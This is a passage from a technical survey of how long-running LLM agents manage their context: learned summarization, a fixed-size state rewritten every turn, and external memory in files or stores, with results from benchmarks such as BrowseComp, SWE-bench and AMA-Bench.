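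SUPO ignores runs that reach the limit on steps or summaries without an answer. Counting them as failures would discourage long runs even when their summaries were good. When Lu and colleagues removed this rule, the models learned to finish before they needed a summary, and success on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, dropped from 53% to 44%.

| Test | GRPO without summaries | SUPO before training | SUPO after training |
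|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym, 128 tasks | 44.5% | 32.8% | 47.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 100 questions | 39.0% | 31.0% | 53.0% |

On CodeGym, SUPO worked with a window of 4,000 tokens and up to seven summaries, and GRPO with a single window of 32,000. SUPO solved only four more tasks than GRPO, but it did so with a much shorter prompt. On BrowseComp-Plus, both had a window of 64,000 tokens, and two summaries gave SUPO three times as much room in total. SUPO made 19.2 tool calls on average, compared with 6.7 for GRPO, so much of its gain may come from being able to search for longer.

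Li and colleagues first tested how much the summaries matter by changing only the model that wrote them for a coding agent, GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent solved 50.5% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. The 6.5-point difference between the two Qwen models is sizeable, given that runs averaged about one compaction each.

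They then trained agents to act and summarize together. Unlike SUPO, their method uses a second model, a critic, to estimate how well a run is going at each token. It also gives earlier segments less credit by multiplying each segment's advantage by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment and $\gamma\lambda$ is slightly below 1. Without this correction, training would treat the final reward as though it came right after every segment. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.9999$, for instance, a segment followed by 20,000 tokens keeps about 14% of its advantage.

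The trained GLM-4.7-Flash scored 5.5 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than the untrained model using compaction. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. The developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2.

It remains hard to tell which summary tokens deserve credit. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a summary differs from an ordinary action because it determines what the agent will see later. Each training update changes the summaries, so the agent has to learn to act from prompts that keep changing.

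A summary also affects the reward only through later actions. Training therefore makes a good summary less likely if the agent then fails, and reinforces a summary that left out a fact if the agent rediscovers it and succeeds. Summaries are also short, so when every token is weighted equally, as in Li and colleagues' method, they contribute little to the training signal. A 1,000-token summary accounts for 5% of it in a run where the model writes 20,000 tokens.

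*ReSum* (2025) avoids some of these problems by training the agent to continue from summaries without training the model that writes them. Training used just 1,000 questions and took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary GRPO, mainly because runs no longer ended when the context window was full. The agent learns to work from the summaries it gets, but its training doesn't add details that the summaries routinely omit.

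### Tests beyond the training length

Lu and colleagues tested whether learned summarizing extends to longer runs. They trained their research agent with at most two summaries per run, then allowed it up to 23, and success on the 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions rose from 53% to 60%. Versions of the method without the rule for unfinished runs, or with a different calculation of the advantage, levelled off at lower success rates.

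This is encouraging evidence that the skill carries over, but it doesn't extend to 256 turns, since the experiments capped runs at 100 steps. The agent was allowed up to 23 summaries, but many questions may have needed far fewer. The gain is seven questions, so its exact size is uncertain.

Li and colleagues allowed up to 250 turns in their tests, but at most three compactions in both training and testing. Training improved compaction within that range, but they didn't test what happens after a fourth summary. In their two studies, Min and colleagues didn't train the agent, and they developed and tested their revised instructions on similarly short tasks.

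T1's training runs levelled off at an average of about 21 turns, while its runs in a detailed Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation averaged 94.4. The final model solved 64.0% of the tasks, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues did not compare runs with and without compaction, so its contribution is unknown. Some of the extra turns were wasted, since the agent used between 164 and 473 turns on six tasks that it had not solved when time ran out.

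*ZipRL* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest increase in turns between training and testing. It trained search agents with at most 20 turns and tested them with up to 256. The agents learned to shorten each retrieved document according to its relevance, and the paper reports that they outperformed other specialised agents of the same size. Four of the five question sets draw on Wikipedia, and similar questions rarely needed more than eight searches in the turn-budget experiments described earlier. Results on those four sets may therefore reveal little about how the agents perform at turn 200, even though the limit was 256.

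## Agents that rewrite a fixed-size state every turn

Compaction rewrites the history only when the prompt gets too long. An agent can instead replace the history every turn with a fixed-size state, a progress report of limited length. Each prompt then holds only the task, the report and the result of the latest action, so the prompt at turn 256 has about the same length and layout as at turn 16. A policy trained on short episodes might keep working in long ones if the reports it reads late in a run also resemble the ones it read in training.

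### The update rule

IterResearch, the research agent that Chen and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 turns, works this way. (*WebResearcher* (2025) had described an earlier version of the idea.) At turn $t$, the prompt is

$$s_t = (q, M_t, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $M_t$ the report, $a_{t-1}$ the last action and $o_{t-1}$ its result. The model reasons, then writes a new report and chooses an action. The software carries out the action and builds the next prompt:

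$$(M_{t+1}, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (q, M_{t+1}, a_t, o_t).$$

The agent discards everything else, including its reasoning. The model writes $M_{t+1}$ before it sees $o_t$, so each result appears in full in only one prompt. If the agent doesn't copy a detail from that prompt into its next report, it has to repeat the search to recover it.

In one published run, an agent is asked what an adult male beetle of the family Micromalthidae will have eaten during its life. At turn 1, the report contains only a plan, and the agent searches for papers. At turn 2, the agent reads the results, adds to the report that male larvae eat their mothers and that adults seem not to feed, and answers "its mother". If it had continued, the third prompt would have contained the report but not the search results.

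The table compares prompt lengths at the rates of the README example, assuming a report of 2,000 tokens.

| | Full history | Fixed-size state |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt at turn 16 | 38,000 | 12,000 |
| Prompt at turn 64 | 134,000 | 12,000 |
| Prompt at turn 256 | 518,000 | 12,000 |
| Total read over 256 turns | 67 million | 3 million |

### What the report has to keep

The method works only if the report keeps everything that later decisions need. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, make this condition exact. Let $M(h)$ be the state that an agent keeps after history $h$, and let $F(h,u)$ be the correct outputs if the inputs $u$ come next. Then any two histories that lead to the same state must also call for the same outputs:

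$$M(h) = M(h') \;\Rightarrow\; F(h,u) = F(h',u) \quad \text{for every possible } u.$$

If the histories fall into $N$ groups that call for different outputs, the state needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits. In one example, an agent has explored a program with a time-zone bug and now only has to say which file to edit and whether the result should include a time zone. Six explorations lead to four different pairs of answers, so two bits are enough.

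How much an agent needs to store depends on what can still happen, not directly on how many turns have passed. An agent that keeps a running maximum needs only one number, however long the list, while an agent that may have to repeat any item needs the whole list. When Mehrotra and colleagues gave models 16 labelled values to store and then asked for arbitrary ones, accuracy was 99.7% with all 16 values available and 9.2% with only the latest two. In a similar task, putting the missing value back into the prompt raised accuracy on the affected steps from 11.3% to 100%, so the missing information had caused those errors.

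A small state works well for research questions because the agent knows from the start what it is looking for. A coding agent, however, may discard a detail from turn 10 and find out only at turn 200 that it matters.

### How IterResearch was trained and compared

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 110,000 runs produced by a larger model, which averaged only 3.7 turns. They then applied reinforcement learning on 4,096 questions that the fine-tuned model had answered correctly in one to three of five attempts. Both stages capped training episodes at 32 turns, according to an appendix.

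Because no prompt depends on the full history, each turn serves as a separate training example. A turn $t$ in a run that ends at turn $T$ gets the reward

$$r_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R, \qquad \gamma = 0.995,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The third turn of a successful run gets 0.99 if the run took 5 turns and 0.92 if it took 20, which favours shorter runs. The effect was small. Agents trained with this discount used 18.0 turns on average, compared with 19.1 for agents trained without it, and their accuracy was about the same.

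To test the format itself, the researchers trained a second agent that kept its full history, using the same training data and tools. They gave it a context window of 64,000 tokens, compared with 40,000 for IterResearch. They also trained a version of the full-history agent partly on IterResearch's runs. The last column shows how much text IterResearch wrote per question.

| Question set | Full history | Full history, with IterResearch's runs | IterResearch | Tokens written |
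|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.7% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 31,000 |
| BrowseComp | 25.4% | 30.1% | 37.3% | 376,000 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 34.6% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 81,000 |
| GAIA | 62.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 33,000 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 55.0% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 32,000 |
| SEAL-0 | 23.4% | 30.6% | 39.6% | 28,000 |
| Average | 36.5% | 41.9% | 49.1% | |

IterResearch beat the full-history agent by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to long prompts, which leave less room for reasoning and keep early mistakes in the context. But the gap was smaller on BrowseComp (11.9 points), where IterResearch wrote more than ten times as much as on most other benchmarks, than on Xbench-DeepSearch and SEAL-0 (about 16 points each). If prompt length were the only cause, the gap should be largest on BrowseComp. Writing a report every turn may also help in short runs,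 by making the agent review what it knows.

Better search habits also account for some of the gap. Training the full-history agent partly on IterResearch's runs closed 5.4 points of the 12.6-point gap without changing how it stored its history. The paper doesn't specify whether the full-history agent went through reinforcement learning. If it didn't, the fairer comparison is with the version of IterResearch that had only been fine-tuned, which averaged 45.5%, 9 points more than the full-history agent.

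The format also seemed to help models that weren't specially trained to use it. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's o3 scored 12.7 points higher when prompted to work this way than with ReAct, which keeps the full history, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 19.2 points higher. But the ReAct scores came from other papers, so differences in tools and prompts could explain part of these gains.

### From 2 to 2,048 allowed turns

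Chen and colleagues then varied the turn budget from 2 to 2,048 on 200 BrowseComp questions. Accuracy increased by a large amount, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Accuracy rises from 5.5% to 50.1% in the main text and from 3.5% to 42.5% in the abstract. An appendix also gives 42.5%, along with 15.2% for a budget of 32. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which amounts to about 15 questions at the largest budget.

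Most of the improvement came at the smaller budgets. Accuracy and the number of turns used both rose fastest between budgets of 16 and 128 turns. With 2,048 turns available, the agent used 80.1 on average, two and a half times the training cap, so many runs must have gone past the cap. Given this average, at most 31% of runs can have reached turn 256 and at most 4% can have used the whole budget, and the true shares may be much lower.

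The curve mainly shows that a limit of 16 or 32 turns cut off runs that could still have succeeded. It provides little evidence about decision quality at turn 1,000, because so few runs can have reached it. There was also no matching sweep for an agent with full history or periodic summaries, so it is unclear how much of the increase depended on rewriting the report every turn.

### Training on two questions and testing on sixteen

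In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) lengthened the task as well as the budget. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that combined two questions, then tested it on tasks that combined up to 16. At each turn, the agent merges its previous notes and the latest search result into a new "internal state", which serves as both reasoning and memory. The software then deletes the older material.

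The table compares it with Qwen2.5-14B, which is twice as large and kept its full history but was not trained on these tasks. It shows the average number of correct answers per task and the length, in tokens, of the longest text the model had to handle at once.

| Questions | MEM1, correct | Qwen2.5-14B, correct | MEM1, tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 640 | 1,560 |
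| 8 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 801 | 4,470 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 1,040 | 3,840 |

MEM1's memory use stayed low, and with 16 questions it answered about three and a half times as many correctly as the larger model. But MEM1's accuracy fell from 35% when it was given two questions at a time to 12% when it was given 16. Going from 8 questions to 16 added only 0.1 correct answers on average.

The turn limit probably explains some of this. On the longer tasks, the agent could take at most 20 turns and search for only one question at a time. It could therefore make at most 19 searches for 16 questions, many of which need two searches. It also took 8.7 seconds per task whether there were 8 or 16 questions, so it apparently did no more work on the longer tasks.

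The scoring may have exaggerated the larger model's collapse. An agent that returned 15 answers to 16 questions got zero, even if all 15 were right, so a model that lost track of the number of questions would score close to zero however many correct answers it had found.

Training mattered more than the format. With 16 questions, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.17 correct answers with its full history and 0.40 in MEM1's format. After training, it averaged 1.97. Zhou and colleagues also had to tell the agent at each turn how many turns remained, because an agent without its history can struggle to judge when to stop.

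### Hundreds of rewrites of one memory

The longest test of repeated rewriting used a reading task rather than one that required acting. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model read a document in 5,000-token pieces and rewrite a 1,024-token memory after each piece. At the end, the model answered a question from the memory alone. They trained it on documents of about 60,000 tokens, or 12 rewrites, and tested it on documents of up to 3.5 million tokens.

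| Document length | Approximate rewrites | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | 11 | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| 448,000 | 90 | 76.6% | 79.7% |
| 896,000 | 180 | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| 1.75 million | 350 | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| 3.5 million | 700 | 71.9% | 71.1% |

Accuracy was only 3 to 5 points lower after 350 rewrites than after 11. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure got much worse as documents grew longer, so the model had to learn to rewrite well.

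The agent also kept facts from early in the document. The researchers placed one group of key facts at the very start and the other at the very end, so the agent had to keep the first group through every rewrite. This did not lower average accuracy at lengths of up to 448,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that a trained model can rewrite a small memory hundreds of times. But the model was given the question before it started reading, and most of the text was irrelevant. It also had no actions to choose, so its mistakes couldn't change what it read next, whereas an agent's mistakes may change the files or pages it sees next.

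Even when the memory stays the same size, training over more updates can help. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained MemoPilot, a model whose only job is to write a memory for another model. The second model plays a series of games against the same opponent and knows nothing of earlier games except what is in the memory, which is limited to 512 tokens. After game $t$, MemoPilot combines the record of that game, $e_t$, with the old memory:

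$$m_t = G(e_t, m_{t-1}).$$

With MemoPilot's memory, the player won an average of 3.28 more rounds than it lost in each six-round game of rock-paper-scissors. The margin was 0.43 rounds with no memory and 0.02 with the full record of earlier games.

Cai and colleagues trained one version on series of two games and another on series of five, and tested both over ten. The five-game version did better, and its lead grew as play went on. Both versions were rewarded only for the result of the next game, so training on longer series did not directly reward planning further ahead. It probably helped by giving the model practice with memories it had already rewritten several times. The test covered only ten updates, each spanning a whole game instead of a single action. Still, the result suggests that keeping the prompt a constant size isn't enough to make late updates resemble early ones.

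### Facts lost before the agent needs them

An agent that rewrites its state every turn has to copy each fact far more often than one that compacts occasionally. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a 1% chance of loss per rewrite as an illustration. At that rate, a fact would survive 256 rewrites only 7.6% of the time. The MemAgent results show that a trained model doesn't lose facts at random, but it can protect only those it recognises as useful. For example, a research agent looking for a composer's date of birth might also read where the composer studied and reasonably leave that out of its state. If the place of study becomes the decisive clue at turn 40, the agent has to find it again.

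Agents also drop facts they clearly need. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained web agents. One, modelled on MemAgent, overwrote its memory at every step. The other added a new note at every step and could not change or delete the old ones. In one task, the agents had to find all reviewers who praised a product's resistance to fingerprints. Both recorded the first reviewer, Rachel, but the overwriting agent dropped her when it added the second, and its final answer was incomplete.

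Error messages disappeared even faster. After the website rejected an invalid action, the overwriting agent's memory still contained the error message two steps later in 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. This agent also tried the same invalid action six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the agent that kept all its notes.

| Agent | 9B model | 27B model | Prompt at step 30 |
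|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no training | 34.2% | 45.4% | 90,000 tokens |
| Overwritten memory, trained | 32.8% | 46.8% | 4,000 tokens |
| Notes that only accumulate, trained | 36.9% | 48.8% | 7,400 tokens |

After training, the smaller agent with overwritten memory did slightly worse than the same model did untrained with its full history. Better examples of how to write the memory raised its success rate to 35.6%, so a large part of the problem is learning to rewrite well. For the larger model, the difference between the two kinds of memory is small compared with the variation between runs. The tests also stopped at 30 steps, and notes that only accumulate would take up far more room by turn 256.

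AgentFold compromises by keeping a separate summary of each step and merging several only when the agent decides that the details no longer matter, so a fact doesn't have to survive a rewrite every turn. Its prompt held about 7,000 tokens after 100 turns. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp after imitation training alone, compared with 34.9% for IterResearch at the same stage and with the same base model. The two used different training data, so the difference is not clear evidence that merging less often works better.

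### Errors written into the report

As with repeated summaries, a false statement in the report can carry over from one version to the next. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced the claims in one run and found false ones that persisted even after observations that should have corrected them. They did not establish how often this happens, since they traced only a single run. Of the four additional training objectives they tested, the one based on predicting rewards improved task scores most, but they did not measure whether it made false claims less persistent.

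The damage from a wrong value in memory depends on whether the agent has other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in agents' memories, which consisted of separate records instead of one report, and 80% of the values were still there at the end of the dialogue. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other records or images did. An agent that keeps one rewritten report usually has no other evidence unless it goes back to the source.

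An agent's old conclusions can also distort its new ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines memories that agents carry from task to task. Forbidding the model to rewrite existing entries improved results by 6.8 points. Also hiding those entries from the model while it wrote new ones improved results by 26.8 points.

Even an accurate memory can go out of date. In rock-paper-scissors, MemoPilot's player did worse against a new opponent when it kept its memory of the previous one (2.56 rounds ahead per game) than when it started with no memory (3.28). In poker, keeping the old memory helped, perhaps because more of it applied to both opponents.

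### The cost of rewriting

Rewriting the state every turn keeps the prompt short, so the model reads fewer tokens, but it has to generate more, which is slower and usually more expensive per token. On two-question tasks, MEM1 took 6.5 seconds, compared with 4.6 for an untrained model of the same size with full history. On 16-question tasks, MEM1 was faster, taking 8.7 seconds compared with 15.5.

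Providers also discount cached input, which makes up nearly the whole prompt of an agent that keeps its full history. A rewritten report is new text every turn, so it doesn't get the discount. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price and output costs five times the normal input price, the fixed-size state is cheaper only in runs of more than about 120 turns, given the prompt lengths in the first table. A shorter report would lower that threshold but might leave out more information.

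## Notes, files and retrieval outside the context

An agent that keeps only a summary, or a rewritten report like IterResearch's, has to rediscover any detail left out of it. External memory avoids this by keeping the full text outside the prompt, in files or a database. The prompt holds an index or a few notes, and the agent fetches items when it needs them. Agents in *UltraHorizon* used a simple version of this when they reread their own notes after the software cleared the history.

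### One write and one later read

In an example from *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to fix a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In its first six turns, it lists the project folder, finds the faulty function, reads two extracts of the code and writes a script that reproduces the bug. These turns take up about 5,400 tokens.

The agent then calls a compression tool to store six items, each under its own label, and replace the six turns with a summary of about 300 tokens. The summary gives the next steps and lists the labels with short descriptions. One label refers to lines 140 to 206 of unitsystem.py, which contain the bug. When the agent is ready to write the fix, it can call a reading tool with that label to get the lines back word for word.

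Let $D$ be the store, $m_0$ the standing instructions, $u$ the task and $\sigma$ the summary with its index. The two operations change the prompt $M$ as follows:

$$\text{write: } D[i] \leftarrow \text{item}_i,\quad M \leftarrow [m_0, u, \sigma]; \qquad \text{read: } M \leftarrow M \oplus D[i].$$

This can fail in four ways:

- The agent never stores the item. Memex, as the system is called, keeps only what the agent chooses to store, so anything else in the replaced turns is gone.
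- The agent never looks the item up. It may not realise that it needs it, or a later summary may drop the label, which leaves the item in the store with no way to reach it.
- The lookup returns the wrong item. Searches by similarity are prone to this when the store holds several nearly identical versions of a file.
- The item is out of date. If the agent has edited unitsystem.py in the meantime, the stored lines no longer match the file.

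If the agent avoided each of these failures 95% of the time, it would have the right detail about 81% of the time. That chance doesn't necessarily fall as the run gets longer, but a detail's chance of surviving repeated summaries does. The advantage disappears if the label must also survive many rewrites, and Memex rewrites its index at every compression.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) removes the first failure by having the software log every observation, action and outcome. The agent searches the log with code, which remained practical for logs of more than 100,000 lines, though the agent still has to know what to search for.

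### Training an agent to use its index

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to use Memex through reinforcement learning, after a warm start on demonstrations. The reward for an episode was

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - P_{\text{context}} - P_{\text{repeat}} - P_{\text{format}}.$$

The penalties, each between 0 and 1, are for letting the prompt grow beyond 8,000 tokens, repeating a tool call when nothing has changed, and writing malformed calls. The software shows the agent how full the prompt is at every step, and the agent decides when to compress.

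The researchers tested the agent on a version of ALFWorld, a text-based household game, that they changed to make memory necessary. They removed the list of valid actions and the opening description of the room, let the agent look around only once per episode, and cut every summary to 300 tokens. An agent that loses the list of locations can therefore recover it only from its store.

| | Before training | After training |
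|---|---|---|
| Success | 24.2% | 85.6% |
| Peak working context | 16,934 tokens | 9,634 tokens |
| Compressions per episode | About 6.5 | About 3 |
| Reads per episode | About 1 | 6 to 7 |

Training made the agent fetch stored items much more often. The agent also compressed its history less often, but this is harder to interpret because it finished its tasks more efficiently and so had less history to compress.

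It is also unclear how much of the gain in success comes from better use of memory, since the agent was learning to play the game at the same time. The main results compare the trained agent only with the same agent before training. An agent trained for equally long with ordinary summaries would be a more informative baseline, though this test's rules would put it at a severe disadvantage.

### Ordinary files as memory

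Coding models can already create, search and read files. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this skill instead of adding special memory tools. When the prompt is nearly full or a stage of the task ends, the software instructs the agent to write a continuation file of up to 8,192 bytes. It then clears the conversation and gives the agent only the file's location, so the agent has to open the file to see its contents. The agent can keep other files too.

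The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four kinds of task, with at most 30 to 42 actions per episode. In the shopping task, the agent makes six purchases, and a later one depends on something it learned earlier. The other three tasks are repairing software, answering research questions and building machine-learning models. Two comparison agents had the same training but a different form of memory. One used CompactionRL, Li and colleagues' method of learning to summarize, and the other had six dedicated memory tools.

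| Memory | Shopping | Coding | Research | Machine learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, untrained | 11.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
| Dedicated tools, trained | 16.7% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 25.3% |
| Summaries, trained | 97.5% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 24.2% | 48.0% |
| Files, trained | 97.1% | 26.6% | 55.5% | 38.3% | 54.4% |

Files beat summaries by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.5). The lead is clear in coding and machine learning, but the difference in research could be due to chance.

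The agent with dedicated tools called them in only 53 of 261,941 training responses and never completed the full sequence of storing an item, retrieving it and using it. Even before training, the model was less likely to produce calls to these tools than equivalent file commands, so the unfamiliar interface may have kept it from getting enough practice to learn to use them.

The contents of the files mattered. Success fell by 14.1 points when Luo and colleagues blanked the saved files just after the first reset, and by 11.5 points when they swapped in notes from a different task. A version trained with only the continuation file reached 41.8%, less than the agent with trained summaries, so the advantage over summaries seems to depend on the additional files.

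The trained agents still kept careless notes. In one machine-learning run, the agent saved its continuation file with the template's placeholder words still in it. After the reset, the file was no use, so the agent searched the project folder, found its unfinished program and fixed the bug that had been blocking it. In a shopping run, the agent recorded a cake flavour in notes.md, but a later checkpoint pointed to session1_note.md. The agent still completed all six purchases.

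The tests on these four tasks had the same action limits as training, so they don't show whether the agents would keep useful notes in much longer runs.

### Prompts rebuilt from structured records

The software can also choose what goes into each prompt, so that the agent doesn't have to remember to look up the essentials. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) does this for engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a metal part under load. The agent follows a plan one step at a time, and in each step it writes commands for the simulation program, checks the result and revises the commands if the result fails.

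Each time the agent moves between these activities, the software discards the conversation and writes a new prompt. The prompt contains the agent's position in the plan, the instructions for the current step and an inventory of the simulation model built so far. A folder holds the script, test results and diagnosis for every attempt, and the agent can open any of them.

Lei and colleagues ran six problems three times each. The prompt started at about 11,000 tokens after every reset and stayed below 55,000, although the runs took 507 to more than 1,100 model calls. Sixteen of the 18 runs gave a result within 10% of the reference value. In one failed run, the agent found a unit mismatch only near the end and damaged the model while trying to fix it. In the other, it reported a stress with the wrong sign, and no check caught the error.

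These runs show that an agent can do useful work over hundreds of calls with a bounded prompt. Lei and colleagues didn't compare this with giving the agent its full history, so the runs don't show that a bounded prompt works better. Dividing the work into small, separately checked steps may have helped as much as the memory did. The agent also had help from a reviewer that stood in for a human engineer. The reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than the agent's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made 27 corrections over the 18 runs.

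In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuild the prompt from five layers for an agent playing the card game Slay the Spire 2. A run takes a median of 67 strategic model calls. The layers are fixed instructions, the legal actions in the current situation, the game's rules, summaries of earlier games, and strategy guides for particular situations. The researchers changed the layers and ran ten games with each version at the lowest difficulty.

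| Version | Wins | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced instructions, no guides or summaries | 3/10 | 70.4 |
| Full instructions, no guides or summaries | 4/10 | 69.6 |
| Full instructions, guides written by people | 6/10 | 85.5 |
| Full instructions, guides filled in from templates | 6/10 | 83.3 |
| Full instructions, guides written by people, summaries of earlier games | 6/10 | 82.1 |

The guides may help, but the difference between three and six wins could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.37$). Adding summaries of earlier games produced no further wins.

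The guides and summaries carry knowledge from one game to the next, so switching them off does little to test forgetting within a game. The agent in the first row had no running record of its strategy, yet it won three games. The game tracks the player's cards, health and map position, so the agent has much less to remember than it would in a research task, for example.

The same stored material, which Cheng and colleagues built from games played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised Qwen 3.6's average score from 14.6 to 26.9 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game, and these changes are uncertain because there were only five games per version.

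Two publicly available agents that keep their full transcript lost all five of their games. One agent's prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a typical prompt in *AgenticSTS*. Cheng and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the systems differ in many other ways. For instance, one of the transcript agents often lost after sending the game invalid actions.

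### Short-lived agents with a shared record

In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang and colleagues extend this approach to several agents and runs of up to a billion tokens. Their software stores every candidate solution and its measured score. In each round, a newly started Advisor agent reads a summary of the results and assigns experiments to several Workers. Each Worker starts a new session for every trial and sees only the task, its assignment, its best solution so far and the feedback on its last trial.

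One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. After a billion tokens, the system averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, compared with 1,276 for the best of three other research systems. On four large programming tasks, with one run each, it trailed the best competitor after a quarter of the token budget but led on all four at the end.

Giving the Workers more information made the results worse. When they could read the whole record and one another's solutions, the program was 5 to 11 cycles slower after another 100 million tokens. In a single full run, it ended up 224 cycles slower. Progress also slowed when the Advisor worked from the raw record instead of a summary. Every version used new sessions, so the experiments support selecting what each agent sees but do not test whether discarding its conversation helps.

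### Comparisons with a long prompt

In direct comparisons, keeping everything in the prompt has often worked better than using external memory. For *AMA-Bench*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected recorded agent runs from six areas, including web browsing, coding and games, and wrote 2,496 questions about them. Each memory system processes a run, then answers questions from what it has stored. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model.

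| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AMA-Agent, the researchers' own system | 57.2% |
| Whole run in the prompt | 51.8% |
| MemoRAG, the best earlier memory system | 46.1% |
| HippoRAG2, the best earlier retrieval system | 44.8% |
| MemAgent | 27.7% |
| MEM1 | 12.3% |

MemAgent and MEM1 did well in their own tests, where the model knew the questions from the start and had been trained to rewrite its memory. Here the model sees the questions only afterwards, and both methods run on a standard model, apparently without that training.

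The researchers used BabyAI, a simple grid world, to find out where information gets lost. They first gave the model the exact turns that contained the answer, then the stored version of those turns, and finally whatever the complete system retrieved.

| System | Original turns | Stored version | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| MEM1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-Mem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
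| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

Nearly all of MemoryBank's loss came at the writing stage, while HippoRAG2 lost more at retrieval. Even when given the original turns, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so better memory alone would not have fixed most of its errors.

AMA-Agent records which action caused which change. To answer a question, it retrieves the five most similar entries and checks whether they are enough. If not, it follows the recorded links or writes a script to search for keywords. Accuracy fell to 43% without the links and to 44% without the extra search tools, both lower than when the whole run was placed in the prompt. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 32-billion-parameter one added only about 4 points on average, while scores differed by up to 45 points between memory systems. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, scored 72.3% with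 the whole run in its prompt.

*AMA-Bench* tests recall rather than action. In *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), agents played six newly generated text games for up to 500 steps. The agents explore, collect materials, craft objects and complete a chain of quests. The table shows results for GPT-5, with token use averaged over five of the games.

| What the agent sees | Quest stages completed | Tokens per step |
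|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47.7% | 51,600 |
| Retrieved items and recent steps | 30.0% | 2,500–3,400 |
| Recent steps only | 24.1% | 2,500–3,400 |

The agent with full history came first in all six games, although most results come from a single run. It was better at remembering what it had done and acquired more kinds of objects. An agent that retrieves only a few past steps resembling the current one can't easily tell what it hasn't tried. Retrieval agents also benefited from seeing their recent steps, which help with tasks such as counting how many of five logs they have collected.

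Even with the full history in the prompt, including error messages, the agents sometimes repeated actions that the game had already rejected several times. In the hardest game, the best agent completed only 2 of 21 stages. None of the agents wrote down crafting recipes for later, although the game allowed them to take notes.

### When stored memory is the better choice

Let $a_L$ be the agent's accuracy with the whole history in the prompt, and $a_S$ its accuracy with a short prompt that contains the right evidence. If the memory system supplies that evidence with probability $r$, and the agent always fails without it, stored memory does better when

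$$r\,a_S > a_L.$$

Suppose $a_S$ is 90%. If the agent scores 80% with its full history ($a_L$), the memory system has to supply the right evidence at least 89% of the time to match that score. If a very long history has reduced $a_L$ to 50%, the memory system only has to supply the right evidence 56% of the time.

Stored memory therefore works better than full history in long runs, but how long the run must be depends on the model. In *AMA-Bench*'s artificial runs, accuracy with everything in the prompt fell sharply beyond 32,000 tokens, while AMA-Agent's accuracy held steady up to 128,000. In Zhang and colleagues' games, GPT-5 still did best with full history at an average of more than 50,000 tokens per step, though this is only possible while the history fits in the context window.

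Retrieval is most reliable when the agent can identify exactly what it needs and where it is stored, for example the script from step 5 of a plan. It is much less reliable when the evidence is spread over many turns or the agent doesn't detect that earlier information is missing from its context. Software that puts the current state into every prompt, as *MarkovSim* does, avoids some of these failures. But its designers have to know in advance what every decision will require, which is easier for an engineering workflow than for an open-ended investigation.

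Stored memory can also be worthwhile because it is cheaper. In the text games, full history used 15 to 20 times as many tokens per step as the other two methods, though discounts for cached text would narrow the price difference. For the same number of tokens, an agent with a short prompt could take many more steps, but these help only if the agent keeps making progress. In the game that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, the agent that saw only its recent steps fell into a narrow range of actions and stopped advancing.

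## Training agents for longer runs

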